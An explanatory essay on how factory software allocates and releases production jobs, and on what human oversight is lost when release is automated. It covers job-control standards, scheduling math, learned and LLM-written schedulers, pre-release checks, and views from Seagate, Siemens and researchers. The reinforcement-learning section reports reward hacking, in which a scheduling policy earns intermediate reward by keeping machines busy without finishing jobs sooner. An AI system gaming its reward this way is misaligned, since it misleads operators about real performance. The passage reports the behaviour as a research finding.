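# Automatic allocation of production jobs to networked machines: what is gained and what human oversight is lost

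## How a production job reaches a machine, and who decides

Production scheduling means deciding which machine makes which piece of work, and in what order. Traditionally, a planner draws up a list of jobs, and an operator, the person who runs or watches a machine on the shop floor, works through it. In some plants, software now draws up the list, and in some of those it also sends jobs to machines without anyone approving the individual decisions. The operator in the traditional arrangement does much more than choose a machine, and it is hard to see what this automation removes without looking at that role.

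### From order to finished part

Suppose a customer orders three hundred blue steel brackets from a plant with a coating line like the one in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues, 2026), which is modelled on a real industrial process. The brackets get a rust-proof base coat and cure in an oven, and a grinding station repairs any flaws. They then wait in a buffer until one of two powder booths is free to spray the colour. After a second oven, yellow and green parts are finished, but blue parts need one more treatment, which only one station on the line can do.

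The order becomes a job, which is a piece of production work, such as one part or one batch, that needs time on one or more machines. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10031-4 ISA-95-4 Job Control* (2024), a standard for passing work between factory software and machines, uses the term "job order" for a request to carry out a unit of work. One customer order can turn into many job orders. In the OPC Foundation's example, an order to package 1,000,000 bottles becomes four requests of 250,000, each of which is split into job orders for particular lines. A job order specifies the procedure to follow and the quantity to make. It can also list the material, equipment and operator training required.

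A planner puts the blue brackets on the day's list with a due date and a booth. Allocation is the choice of machine and of the job's place in that machine's queue. The list goes into the manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks jobs and machines and passes instructions between planning and the shop floor. TechTarget's *manufacturing execution system (MES)* defines this tracking as running from the release of an order to the delivery of finished goods. The job then goes to a machine's controller or, for manual work, to a screen or a sheet of paper at the workstation.

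The operator at the booth has to pick one of several waiting jobs. Shops often have a dispatching rule, a fixed rule for choosing the next job, such as earliest due date first. The operator can treat the rule as a default. Going from blue to yellow requires a thorough clean of the booth, while going from one yellow to another requires much less. So an operator who has just finished a yellow job may well run another yellow job before the blue brackets, even though the blue ones are due sooner. The operator then makes checks that nobody would call scheduling: whether these are the brackets on the ticket, whether someone ground out the flaw in the base coat, whether the powder in the hopper is the right blue, and whether the booth is spraying the way it did yesterday. If everything is in order, the operator presses start.

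Pressing start releases a job, turning a proposed allocation into an instruction that the machine or its attendant carries out. Under the OPC Foundation's *ISA95JobOrderReceiverObjectType*, the part of the job-control standard that covers incoming jobs, every stored job is either NotAllowedToStart or AllowedToStart before it runs. The Store command files the job in the first state. Start moves it to the second, and the receiving system may then begin the work by itself as soon as resources and priorities allow. StoreAndStart does both at once. Start takes a job number and a comment on the reason for the command, but the comment may be empty. A planner's carefully considered decision and a program's automatic call can therefore reach the machine in exactly the same form.

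### Why the choice is hard

*Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (Ariño Fernández, 2025) gives the example of a workshop making a table, a chair and a cabinet. Each piece needs the cutting machine, the sanding machine and the assembly station. The table and the chair go from cutting to sanding to assembly. The cabinet goes to assembly before sanding, and those two steps take three hours each. If every machine takes the shortest waiting operation first, the cabinet is cut last. It leaves the cutting machine after five hours, waits two more while the table occupies the assembly station, and comes off the sander at hour thirteen. If the cabinet is cut first, the makespan, which is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, can fall from thirteen hours to ten with the same machines and the same work.

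Three jobs can be run in six orders on each of three machines, which gives 216 combinations, some of them unworkable because two machines would each wait for the other. With ten jobs on ten machines, the count is roughly a 4 followed by 65 zeros. *Enterprise Resource Planning Using Multi-type Transformers in Ferro-Titanium Industry* (2026) notes that trying every sequence is impractical even for a modest shop. Computer scientists class the problem as NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best schedule in a manageable time as the shop grows, and most experts doubt that one exists.

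Good software copes better than the raw count suggests, but only up to a point. Balatsos, Liakos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, ran an optimiser on real orders from a plant that makes solid oral medicines. For 10 jobs, it found a schedule and proved it the best possible in 35 seconds. For 84 jobs, the gap between the best schedule it had found and the theoretical limit was still almost 15% after two hours. A simpler procedure had already assigned each operation to a machine, so the optimiser only had to decide the order and timing.

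That test also used a fixed set of orders. In a factory, machines break down, urgent jobs arrive, and steps take longer than the table lists. Such events quickly make any full schedule obsolete. Ariño Fernández gives this as a reason why dispatching rules are so common, since a rule can be applied to the jobs waiting now without a plan.

A rule's weakness is that it responds only to its inputs. In an example from Kröger and colleagues, if the special station for blue parts fails, the people running the line stop sending blue parts to the booths. An earliest-due-date rule may keep painting them until the buffer has none left, and the blue parts then have nowhere to go. The paper presents this as a description of practice, without measurements. Its experiments compared learned schedulers with rules alone, in a simulation without operators. Kröger and colleagues accept that a fair test would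 compare the software with rules and operators together, since they say that combination governs industrial practice today.

A digital twin can give software more information about a machine. It is a software copy of the machine's state that the machine's sensors and controller keep current, and the information it adds is limited to what the sensors can measure.

Many firms still plan production in spreadsheets. Mira Grünhaupt, who works for the scheduling vendor PAILOT, gave two reasons in *From Excel to AI*, an interview with the electronics trade publication Evertiq. The first is that planning grew more complex product by product, and Excel was the practical way to keep up. The second is that, until recently, much planning software was either too slow, sometimes needing an overnight run, or too rigid to account for staff skills, changeovers, missing material and alternative machines, so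 planners went back to adjusting schedules by hand. PAILOT sells software that replaces spreadsheets, and Grünhaupt gives no figure for how many manufacturers still plan this way.

The medicines plant's experience is consistent with this, though. The plant moved from spreadsheets and wall boards to a commercial scheduling platform. Balatsos and colleagues, most of whom work at Pfizer, report that the platform gave the site only limited control over the full set of shop-floor rules. The plans from the site's own system left out some of those rules, so someone presumably had to apply them before the jobs reached the machines.

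### How far the person steps back

Several arrangements lie between a planner with a spreadsheet and a factory with nobody in it. It helps to distinguish them by what happens when the person does nothing.

Where the person decides and the software only advises, the software may rank the waiting jobs or warn that one will be late, but no job starts until a person chooses it. In other systems, the software allocates each job, and the job waits until a person approves the allocation. The computer maker Lenovo seems to work roughly like this. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such systems reach the factory floor, describes a Lenovo rollout across four plants and 43 assembly lines in which planners review the schedules and can modify them.

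The bigger change comes when the software releases the job while a person watches and may step in. The job then runs unless someone stops it, even if the operator is busy at another machine. In a further arrangement, no one watches the releases, though someone may still read the weekly figures. Both are automatic release, meaning that no person approves the individual allocation. Outsiders can't always easily tell whether a plant releases jobs this way. The disk-drive maker Seagate has had a scheduler in continuous operation since June 2022 with operators monitoring it, which sounds like the first arrangement. But Liu and colleagues warn that daily use alone does not show that a system releases jobs by itself.

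In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use "human in the loop" when a person takes an active part in the decision, and "human on the loop" when the system works independently while a person monitors it and intervenes if something looks wrong. They think the second arrangement is suitable for low-risk uses. Their examples come from medicine, lending and education, but both terms apply reasonably well to a factory. Their third term, "human in command", is less clear. In one passage it means authority over what the system is for, and in another it describes a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations. These are different powers, which a factory can give to different people.

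### Four rights

Liu and colleagues distinguish four rights a human can have over a scheduler: to specify the problem, to release a schedule, to intervene, and to change the system. Discussions of keeping a human "in control" often treat these as one.

Whoever specifies the problem decides what counts as a good schedule and which constraints bind. In the coating study, the researchers used their judgement to set the weights at 5 for delay, 0.6 for setup time and 0.4 for deviation from the planned finishing time. Anyone who changes these weights changes which job runs next, without assigning any job directly. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) describes a model that treats all jobs alike by default, so a batch of vaccine gets no preference until someone enters a weight for it.

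The right to release, already familiar from the powder booth, is the right to decide that a particular job may start now on a particular machine.

Intervention means holding, stopping or overriding a job, and its value depends heavily on timing. Under the OPC Foundation's standard, a person or program can revoke a start only before the job begins; after that, they can only pause it, stop it early or abort it. Intervention also depends on knowing why the software acted as it did. The scheduler in *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* logs each decision with the ordering constraint behind it, the slack it used up and the margin left before the deadline, so that an operator can audit or override it as it runs. These entries cover only time and order, so an operator worried about the spray gun would find nothing about it in the log.

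The right to change the system covers retraining it, updating its data, replacing it or switching it off. Even changes that look routine can matter, since Kröger and colleagues report that minor adjustments to the training settings can significantly alter how a learned scheduler performs.

None of these rights follows from the design of the software. Liu and colleagues use the term "technical authority" for something different, which is whether a learned model or a conventional optimiser fixes the content of a schedule so that nothing later can change it. Knowing which component has that authority does not show who may approve or stop the schedule, and neither does seeing a person at a screen.

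So a factory can automate release and leave the other three rights with people. The production manager sets the weights, the operator keeps a stop button, an engineer signs off each update, and jobs go to the booths without anyone pressing start. Liu and colleagues propose that each right works best with whoever has the relevant information and is accountable for the result, provided coordination is quick enough and a bad decision can be reversed. They derive this from organisation theory. The field cases in their review show different ways of dividing the rights, with no measurement of which works better.

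Release was when the operator stood at the booth with the brackets in view, so a factory that automates only this step can lose more than it appears to on paper, even though release is arguably the dullest of the four decisions. When the blue station was down and the operator ran yellow parts instead, the manufacturing execution system would have recorded a change of sequence. It would not have recorded a check on the downstream machine, because nobody had called it a check. The operator's look at the hopper left no record either. Any judgement about automatic release therefore has to start by identifying the checks that operators made while choosing a job and that nobody wrote down as checks.

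## How software assigns and releases jobs without an operator

*SDNator is Not Another SDN Controller*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, describes a control system for a fleet of 3D printers. Unlike at the powder booth, no one has to press start. The paper seems to date from about 2020, the year of its newest references.

### A printer fleet with one scheduler

SDNator is a framework for connecting separate programs. Each program publishes its data under a label, and any other program can subscribe to that label. Lin and colleagues use it to link the parts of a printing operation.

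A job creator issues production orders at preset times, and a job scheduler assigns the jobs to printers. The scheduler can use several digital twins for each printer. One tracks whether the printer is idle or running. Another tracks the printer's queue, including its length and when it should be empty. Another monitors two sensors for signs that a print is going wrong. A program called the data driver then sends each assignment to its printer and returns the printer's latest state to the twins.

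No one approves the job at any stage, so its release is automatic. The assigned job joins the printer's queue and starts when the earlier jobs have finished.

Lin and colleagues compare four ways of allocating the jobs:

- In the decentralised method, each printer takes an order when its own queue is empty, with no information about the other printers. Volunteers who printed protective equipment at home during the COVID-19 pandemic worked roughly like this.
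- In the centralised baseline, the scheduler has a list of the printers but no information about their state, and it spreads the jobs evenly.
- In the first-come, first-served method, the scheduler takes jobs in order of arrival and uses each printer's availability and queue length to place them.
- In the dynamic method, the scheduler solves an optimisation problem, using each printer's availability, its setup time and the time at which its queue should be empty.

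When the sensors indicate an anomaly, the twins schedule maintenance for the printer and stop the current print to save time and material. The job then has to start again. The decentralised method restarts it on the same printer, while the scheduler in the centralised methods may send it to a different one, again without an operator's approval.

Compared with uncoordinated printers, the dynamic method cut normal production time by up to nearly 40% and the time for urgent orders by more than 50%. In the test without anomalies, spreading the jobs evenly did about as well as first come, first served, so live information about the queues seems to have added little until an optimiser used it. Only the dynamic method could move urgent jobs to the front of a queue, while the other three processed jobs in order. Some of the gain for urgent orders therefore comes from reordering the queue, which a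 planner could also do without software.

Lin and colleagues emulated the fleet with a program that imitates the control interface of the Ultimaker 3, a desktop printer, and simulated anomalies as random events. Emulated printers have no finished parts to remove, a task that usually brings a person to a real desktop printer between jobs. Uncoordinated printers are also a weak baseline, since a factory with a planner already coordinates its machines.

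Most of the framework's safeguards deal with programs that stop working. Each program sends a regular signal to show that it is running, and if the signal stops, the framework can switch to a spare copy. Lin and colleagues leave the detection of wrong data to the programs that use the data. So the framework would detect that a digital twin had stopped sending its signal, but it would pass on wrong temperature readings from one that was still running.

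### The makespan calculation

Lin and colleagues use an integer linear program, which they describe in words, to set how many jobs each printer receives. In this kind of problem, the unknowns are whole numbers and every condition is a simple sum. If the jobs differ in length, the standard version needs a yes-or-no variable for each pair of job and printer.

Let x(j, m) be 1 if job j goes to printer m and 0 if it does not. Let p(j) be the time job j takes, and r(m) the time until printer m becomes free. The program looks for the smallest number C that meets two conditions:

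- For every job j, the sum of x(j, m) over all printers equals 1.
- For every printer m, r(m) plus the sum of p(j) · x(j, m) over all jobs is at most C.

The first condition requires each job to be assigned to exactly one printer. The second requires every printer to finish by time C, so the smallest possible C is the makespan of the best plan.

Jobs that visit several machines, like the table and the cabinet in the furniture workshop, also need a start time for each operation. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) gives the usual conditions. If operation k of job j starts at S(j, k) and takes p(j, k), the next operation of that job must start at S(j, k) + p(j, k) or later, and C must be at least as large as every finishing time. For any two operations on the same machine, one must finish before the other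 starts. Most of the difficulty comes from this last condition, because it requires choosing which operation goes first, and a large shop has a great many such choices.

A small case shows what the calculation leaves out. Six jobs of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 hours are waiting for three idle printers, A, B and C. The work adds up to 15 hours, so three printers need at least five hours. Both of these plans achieve that:

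| | Printer A | Printer B | Printer C | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 4 + 1 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 hours |
| Second plan | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 1 | 5 hours |

Now suppose C is not qualified for the 3-hour jobs, meaning nobody has documented that it can make those parts within specification. Then only the second plan is acceptable. But the two conditions above don't cover qualification, so both plans score the same and the program may return either.

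If jobs of equal length count separately, twelve allocations finish in five hours, and eight of them put a 3-hour job on C. A solver could return any of those eight without error, since each satisfies every condition in the program and the solver could prove that no plan is faster.

The remedy is to add the condition x(j, C) = 0 for each of the 3-hour jobs. That leaves four allocations, all acceptable, and the makespan is still five hours. The condition adds almost no computation, but it is harder to make sure that somebody knows the rule exists and writes it down.

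Rules of this kind can be coarse. In *A Memory-Augmented LLM-Driven Method for Autonomous Merging of 3D Printing Work Orders* (2025), a software agent matches orders to printers using a table of each printer's material and build size. The table would keep an epoxy part away from a printer loaded with PLA, a common printing plastic. But the two epoxy printers have identical entries, so if one made inaccurate parts, the agent could not tell from the table that it should use the other.

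### Policies trained in a simulator

An optimiser has to solve the problem again whenever something important changes. The alternative is to train a policy, a function that picks the next assignment based on the current situation. Researchers usually do this with reinforcement learning. The policy makes decisions in a simulator and receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

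The state is the situation at a given moment. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) leaves completed operations and machines with no work left out of the state. For the six jobs, the state could consist of the jobs still waiting and the time until each printer is free. An action pairs an operation with a machine that can run it. The six jobs and three printers start with eighteen possible pairings, or sixteen if someone has encoded the rule about C.

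A neural network scores each pairing of an operation with a machine and turns the scores into probabilities. *RESCHED* (2026) uses this method and excludes a pairing only if an earlier operation has not finished or the machine cannot run the operation. The network must learn any other reasons to prefer one pairing over another.

*PLAN* (2026) defines the reward as the estimated makespan before an action minus the estimated makespan after it. In the six-job case, the estimate starts at five hours. If the policy puts both 3-hour jobs on B, B will need six hours, so the estimate rises to six and the second of these assignments earns −1. Over a whole schedule, the rewards add up to the first estimate minus the final makespan, so the policy with the highest total reward produces the shortest schedule.

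Lassoued and colleagues give the policy no reward until the last job is finished, when its reward is the negative of the makespan. This makes it harder to work out which of many decisions caused a good result. Even so, it did better in their experiments than step-by-step rewards, such as one for keeping machines busy. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy earns more of the intermediate reward, for example by keeping machines busy, without finishing the jobs any sooner.

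All of these rewards measure time, so a spoiled part from printer C gets the same reward as a good one unless somebody adds a penalty. Liu and colleagues list badly specified rewards and simulator errors among the main risks of this kind of training.

Lassoued and colleagues' simulator is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as work proceeds. Each token stands for an operation, and its "colour" records which machine can process it. At every step, the net determines which moves are allowed, and a mask scores the forbidden ones so low that the policy has practically no chance of choosing them. When a simulated machine breaks down, the mask removes it and the policy takes the best remaining move. Breakdown times come from a Weibull distribution, which can represent machines that fail more often as they wear out. New jobs arrive at intervals drawn from a gamma distribution,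 so they can come in bursts.

This simulator assumes that a job interrupted by a breakdown resumes where it stopped, but Lin and colleagues' printers have to start a failed print again. A policy trained in the simulator would therefore underestimate how much work the printers would lose in a breakdown, and its score there would not reflect this error.

Lassoued and colleagues also test a second kind of masking. Training penalises the policy for giving any probability to a forbidden move, so that it learns the rules and depends less on an outside mask. They don't use this for breakdowns, since a breakdown is an outside event that the policy can't learn from. For a rule about printer C, an outside mask blocks the forbidden pairing every time, while a learned penalty only makes it very unlikely. It would be sensible to keep the mask wherever breaking the rule means scrapping the part.

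Training by imitation does not use a reward. Ariño Fernández computed optimal schedules for small problems and trained models to make the same choices. But a schedule is optimal only for the conditions somebody wrote into the problem. If the rule about C were missing, the model would learn from supposedly optimal schedules to send 3-hour jobs to C.

### Language models that write schedulers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have several uses in scheduling, the most direct of which is producing the schedule itself. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026), a survey, describes a set of 120,000 examples made to train a small model, Phi-3-Mini, to solve job-shop problems. *DScheLLM* (2026) describes this line of work as going straight from the problem to a schedule.

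Other researchers have a conventional solver produce the schedule and a language model write the solver's instructions. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tested this on six problems with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received a plain-language description of the plant and the layout of its database, and had to write a complete program in constraint programming, a method in which the programmer states the rules and a solver searches for schedules that obey them.

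One of the six problems closely resembles the case of printer C. An injection-moulding plant has 18 operations, eight presses and three operators who serve all the presses. Each operation can run only on a press that holds its mould, so only 38 of the 144 pairings of operation and press are allowed. The language model had to find that rule in the description and turn it into code.

A single request to a language model produced a correct program 14.8% of the time. Letting the model look up the solver's documentation raised this to 33.3%. When one agent worked out the mathematics and another wrote the code with access to the documentation, 59.3% of the programs were correct, and 80.6% on the four simpler problems. In the first two set-ups, coding errors caused more failures than misunderstanding the problem did. When the researchers corrected only the coding errors in the two-agent programs,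 77.8% were correct. The models had one attempt at each program and could not fix their errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both over a year old when the paper appeared, so current models would probably do better.

How the test was scored matters more here than the exact percentages. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues counted a program as correct if it ran without errors and reported the same objective value as their reference solution, which for most of the problems was the makespan. A program for the six printing jobs that left out the rule about C would still report five hours and pass. They do acknowledge "silent" errors, where the code runs but its meaning differs from the intended one, but their scoring catches such an error only if it changes the objective value.

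In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, Li and Li (2026) use a language model to write the rules for a simulated factory with three production lines and automated vehicles that carry parts between stations. The rules choose a line for each product, rank the transport tasks, pick a vehicle and decide when vehicles should charge. After a batch of simulations, one agent reads the event log of the worst run and suggests what caused the delays. Other agents rewrite the rules' code accordingly, and the new version replaces the old one only if its average score is higher.

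The language model makes no decisions while the factory is running, because the rules stay fixed during each simulation. In the best of five attempts, the score rose from 62.49 to 78.61 out of 100, partly because vehicles charged earlier and the rules took distance into account when assigning them. The score combines eight measures, with 40% of the weight on production efficiency, 30% on quality and cost, and 30% on the vehicles. Since Li and Li select versions on the total alone, a version that made quality slightly worse could still be chosen if it was fast enough. An engineer can at least read the resulting code before using it, which is much easier than inspecting the weights of a neural network.

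### Which component fixes the schedule

Many schedulers combine a learned model with a conventional solver. Whether the solver can correct the model's mistakes depends on which of them has technical authority. Liu and colleagues test this by first asking whether the learned model fixes or removes any choice that no later component can restore. If it doesn't, the system is solver-led. If it does, the system has shared authority when a conventional procedure also decides part of the schedule for itself, and is model-led otherwise.

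In a solver-led system, a learned model might suggest a starting schedule, which the solver can overwrite completely. In a shared system, the model might assign some operations to particular machines and leave the solver to assign the rest and set the times. The policies trained in simulators are typically model-led. They choose assignments one at a time, and the surrounding software only applies fixed rules. A program that can only accept or reject a finished schedule does not share authority in this sense, because it cannot substitute a different one.

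Suppose that, in the six-job case, a learned model assigns both 3-hour jobs to printer B and a solver places the other four. The solver's best plan then takes six hours. It can correctly prove that this is optimal for the choices it had left, but the model's assignments exclude the five-hour plans. Liu and colleagues note that in published results, too, a solver's guarantee covers only the part of the problem that the learned model left open.

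Lin and colleagues' printer controller is solver-led by this test, since no learned model determines any of the allocation. Programs written by language models are harder to classify. They look solver-led because the solver produces the whole schedule, but the solver cannot correct the error if the language model omits or invents a rule. Arguably, the language model has taken over some of the authority to specify the problem, which may matter more than what arranges the jobs afterwards.

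Liu and colleagues don't rank the three arrangements, because the studies they reviewed do not compare complete systems on equal terms. They propose that giving a learned model more authority is worthwhile where producing the schedule is the slowest step and the problem stays the same. Where the constraints, routes or objectives keep changing, they expect leaving decisions open to a solver to work better. This is a hypothesis from management theory, though the printer example gives it some support. If an engineer discovers on Tuesday that C makes bad parts, a solver needs one new line and a learned policy with an outside mask needs a similar change to the mask, but a policy that learned its rules through penalties may need retraining.

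### Checking a schedule before release

Assurance means the checks that support releasing an allocation and the plan for when a check fails. Liu and colleagues divide it into feasibility, performance, applicability and recovery.

A schedule is feasible if it obeys the stated constraints. The reviewed studies mostly ensure this while the schedule is being built. Some systems let the policy choose only from permitted moves, for example by masking the others. Others have a solver complete the schedule under the constraints. Both methods enforce only the rules that somebody encoded, so the first plan for the six jobs would count as feasible in a system with no rule about C.

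A further safeguard would be an independent checker, a separately written program that tests the finished schedule against the constraints again. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence of one in their representative records. One record, from Seagate, describes automatic validation, but not in enough detail to show whether a separate program checked each schedule. Because Liu and colleagues picked studies for variety, their review does not show how common independent checkers are in factories.

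Such a check is practical. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues ran one on their own reference schedules without relying on the solver, testing for problems such as overlapping jobs on a machine and overfull buffers. It would catch many of the silent coding errors that language models make, but only if the checker included the rule that was broken. If the scheduler and the checker read the same list of qualified machines, and the list wrongly includes C, both will accept jobs assigned to C. A checker can catch this error only if its rules come from a different source, such as inspection records or the people who run the printers.

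Performance is how good the schedule is. A company can assess it by comparing schedules on a measure such as lateness. A solver can also prove a limit, such as that 15 hours of work on three printers must take at least five hours. Where times are uncertain, a simulation can estimate the average result or the risk of a bad one. A proof is the strongest of these forms of evidence only if its inputs are right. If the 4-hour job really takes five hours, the second plan takes six hours instead of five.

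Applicability is whether the evidence covers the present case. Testing a policy on jobs that resume after a breakdown does not show how it would perform on prints that must restart from the beginning. A controller tested on emulated printers may work well with real ones, but this must be tested separately. Liu and colleagues report that there is less evidence on applicability than on feasibility or performance, especially on detecting when a system has left its tested conditions and on retesting it after a change. This gap is a particular problem for automatic release, because the system keeps releasing jobs even if nobody has noticed the change.

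Recovery begins when a check fails or no acceptable schedule is ready in time. In one of the review's examples, Kotary and colleagues (2022) provided a simpler backup method but never needed it in their tests. In another, Lenovo's planners could request a new schedule instead of editing the existing one, though the published account omits how often they did either and whether they finished in time. Liu and colleagues argue that a backup supports automatic release only if it can produce another schedule and a person or program can check that schedule before the deadline. The printer fleet's spare copy of the scheduler would not be enough on its own, because it protects against a crash but runs the same calculation with the same missing rule.

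Breakdowns after release raise the same problem. Suppose the printers are following the second plan, the acceptable one. After an hour, C has finished its 1-hour job, and A's sensors report an anomaly that puts A out of use for the day. A's 3-hour job must start again on B or C. Either choice allows all the work to finish at hour eight, the earliest possible time, if the remaining jobs are arranged to suit, so the makespan is no basis for preferring B. A planner who had checked the morning's plan and found nothing wrong would need to check the new one too, but in Lin and colleagues' workflow the job could already be in C's queue.

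## Three views on who should release a job

People who favour automatic release value a scheduler's ability to move a job to another machine before anyone has looked at the new plan. People who favour approval would make the job wait until someone had approved the change. A compromise is to let the software release most jobs and hold back those where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Under all three arrangements, people still decide what counts as a good schedule. The arrangements differ in who releases each job and what happens if nobody has time to look at it.

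### Automatic release

The idea of the "autonomous fab" comes from the semiconductor industry. A fab is a factory that makes chips or similar components on thin discs called wafers, which move between machines in batches called lots. In *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution*, Steele, Elaoud and colleagues (2024) write that companies such as Seagate want an autonomous fab, in which software makes decisions at every level, from supply-chain planning to the scheduling of individual machines. They say this is because production keeps getting more complex and labour is in short supply. Two of the six authors work at Seagate, whose plant in Northern Ireland makes a quarter of the world's read-write heads for hard disks. The other four work at Flexciton, which developed the software the paper describes.

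Their argument about complexity mostly concerns side effects. A planner who raises the priority of a late lot makes other lots wait, and usually can't tell which ones or for how long. As Steele and colleagues put it, "if every lot is 'hot,' then effectively none are". Fabs also use rules of thumb, such as holding back a lot that is heading for a congested machine or hurrying work towards an idle one. These rules ignore the rest of the line, so they can reduce the factory's total output. The same objection applies to the powder-booth operator who switched to yellow parts when the blue station failed. The switch made sense at the booth, but the operator couldn't see whether it would cause a shortage or a pile-up elsewhere.

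Flexciton's planning system sets targets for the whole factory at once. It calculates how many lots of each product each group of machines should process in periods of a few hours. The schedulers for individual machines then penalize schedules that fall short of these targets. A person who swaps two lots at one machine may therefore disturb a plan that covers the whole factory.

Steele and colleagues also report that during an "excursion", when the fab scraps many lots and takes machines offline, the system can change the plan without manual intervention so that other machines don't run out of work. Supporters of automatic release see this as the time when waiting for approval would do the most harm. A sceptic could reply that this is also when a person most needs to check what is happening, because changing the plan keeps the machines busy but doesn't identify why the lots were bad.

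Steele and colleagues give no figures for the labour shortage. The builders of China's lights-out factories, which have so few people on the floor that they can run in the dark, are more specific about labour. In *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to a lights-out factory"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) describe a workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten o'clock at night. Driverless carts bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms load the machines. Wang Xianchun, who runs a lathe section there, told the reporters that one person used to look after one or two machines at most and load them by hand. He said efficiency had risen by 50%, but 武 and 洪 do not explain how the company measured this. The company has converted three workshops so far.

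An unlit factory doesn't necessarily release jobs automatically, though. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, which 武 and 洪 also visited, staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. People who work away from a dark shop floor may still approve its jobs, so unlit factories are better evidence of what their builders want than of how they divide decisions between people and software.

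Another argument for automatic release is consistency. If the day operator puts the due date first and the night operator avoids cleaning the booth, the same order may be finished on different days depending on who is working. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) argues that a person under bad management, in poor health or without enough training may be less predictable than a program with fixed settings, though it discusses AI oversight in general and does not measure differences between shifts. Consistency helps only if the rule is good, since a scheduler with no rule about printer C would make the same mistake on every shift.

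Supporters of the autonomous fab would still give people a role. In Flexciton's system, people choose the balance between goals such as speed and total output. The system also ranks possible improvements, such as approving another machine for a particular process, and staff discuss them in daily production meetings. So people keep the right to specify the problem and some of the right to change the system. Supporters consider this a better use of people's time than approving each lot.

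### Approval by a person

The case for approval starts with responsibility. If a job ruins a batch or hurts someone, a person will have to answer for it, and it is unreasonable to blame someone who had no chance to refuse the job. That person should also be close enough to the work to have a reason for refusing. When approval is required, a job that nobody has looked at doesn't start, so a busy operator causes a delay instead of letting a bad job through.

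Salgado-Criado found strong support for the part of this argument about responsibility. In 2023, he interviewed ten executives in Spain who used AI for tasks such as setting air fares, pricing hotel rooms, assessing bank risk and planning shop discounts. In every case they described, a person was responsible for overseeing the system, mainly for accountability. Some also thought people were better at weighing several goals, because a pricing algorithm often optimises for only one, usually financial performance.

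None of the ten worked in manufacturing, although Salgado-Criado also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. He presents the study as a source of hypotheses, and a sample this small can support little more. The study also supports approval less directly than it first appears to, because the executives wanted a named person to be responsible for the system, but that person did not necessarily approve each decision.

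The best-known current factory example is the Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, which employs about 1,000 people. In an October 2026 press release, Siemens describes a planning tool it developed there with the chip company NVIDIA. Planners used to rely on experience to weigh capacity, materials, delivery dates and production lines against each other. Now, when an order arrives, an AI agent generates several production scenarios and shows the planners how each would affect the plant's performance measures. The company tests each proposal on a digital twin of the entire plant before putting it into practice. Siemens says this can cut costs by up to 20%, but that figure is a potential saving, not a measured average.

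Siemens says that the agent "supports" planning but doesn't state outright who makes the final choice. Press coverage is clearer. According to *Industrie* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, a person ultimately decides how to carry out the plan in dialogue with AI agents. Леви says the same in *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision stays with a person"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

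This arrangement has an advantage over asking a planner to approve a single finished schedule. The planner can compare several options and their consequences, and the digital twin may reveal a clash that both the planner and the agent had missed. But the twin, like any other checker, can test only what somebody has modelled.

The approval at Erlangen also seems to apply to a plan, which is different from approving a job at the machine. A planner can accept the day's schedule in the morning without knowing that a bracket will reach the booth that afternoon with a flaw in its base coat. If approval is valuable because the approver is close to the work, somebody at the machine also needs the right to refuse a job. The published accounts don't explain how jobs start on the Erlangen lines, so the project is good evidence for approving plans but provides little evidence about releasing individual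 jobs.

Siemens and NVIDIA also do not present human approval as a principle. In a joint release of January 2026, they said that they wanted to build the world's first fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites, starting with Erlangen. An "AI Brain" would continuously analyse the plant's digital twin, test improvements there and apply the successful ones on the shop floor. Cedrik Neike, a member of the Siemens managing board, told dpa that companies could previously automate 30 or 40% of a factory and that AI would make 70 or 80% possible. He argued that only AI could keep raising productivity and secure production in high-wage countries. The planners at Erlangen may therefore keep the final decision only until the companies trust the software to make it.

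Neither Siemens nor the two press reports quote a planner, an operator or the plant's works council, the body elected to represent its employees. These are the people with the most obvious interest in a right to refuse a job. An employee might want that right for reasons that a cost estimate leaves out, such as not having to run a job they consider unsafe.

Salgado-Criado doubts that accountability requires a person to make each decision. If a lift malfunctions and injures its passengers, he notes, the manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may be responsible, though nobody approved that journey. He also cites the criticism that a human overseer can become a scapegoat who shields the company from blame. A supporter of human approval can accept both points and still say that a factory needs someone able to stop a bad job before it starts. That argument depends less on responsibility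 than on whether the person would stop the job.

### Release within limits

Whether software releases every job or a person approves every job, a cheap bracket is handled the same way as a valuable batch of medicine. The alternative is for people to set limits, let the software release jobs within them, and handle the exceptions themselves.

Liu and colleagues give the most precise version of this view. In one proposition, they expect wider use of automatic release to become more valuable, compared with approving jobs case by case, as mistakes become less costly, checks cover more of what can go wrong, and the company becomes better able to produce an acceptable alternative before the deadline. The company must subtract the cost of the extra checks and backup capacity from any gain. It must meet safety and legal requirements first, so saving planners' time can't compensate for an unsafe job.

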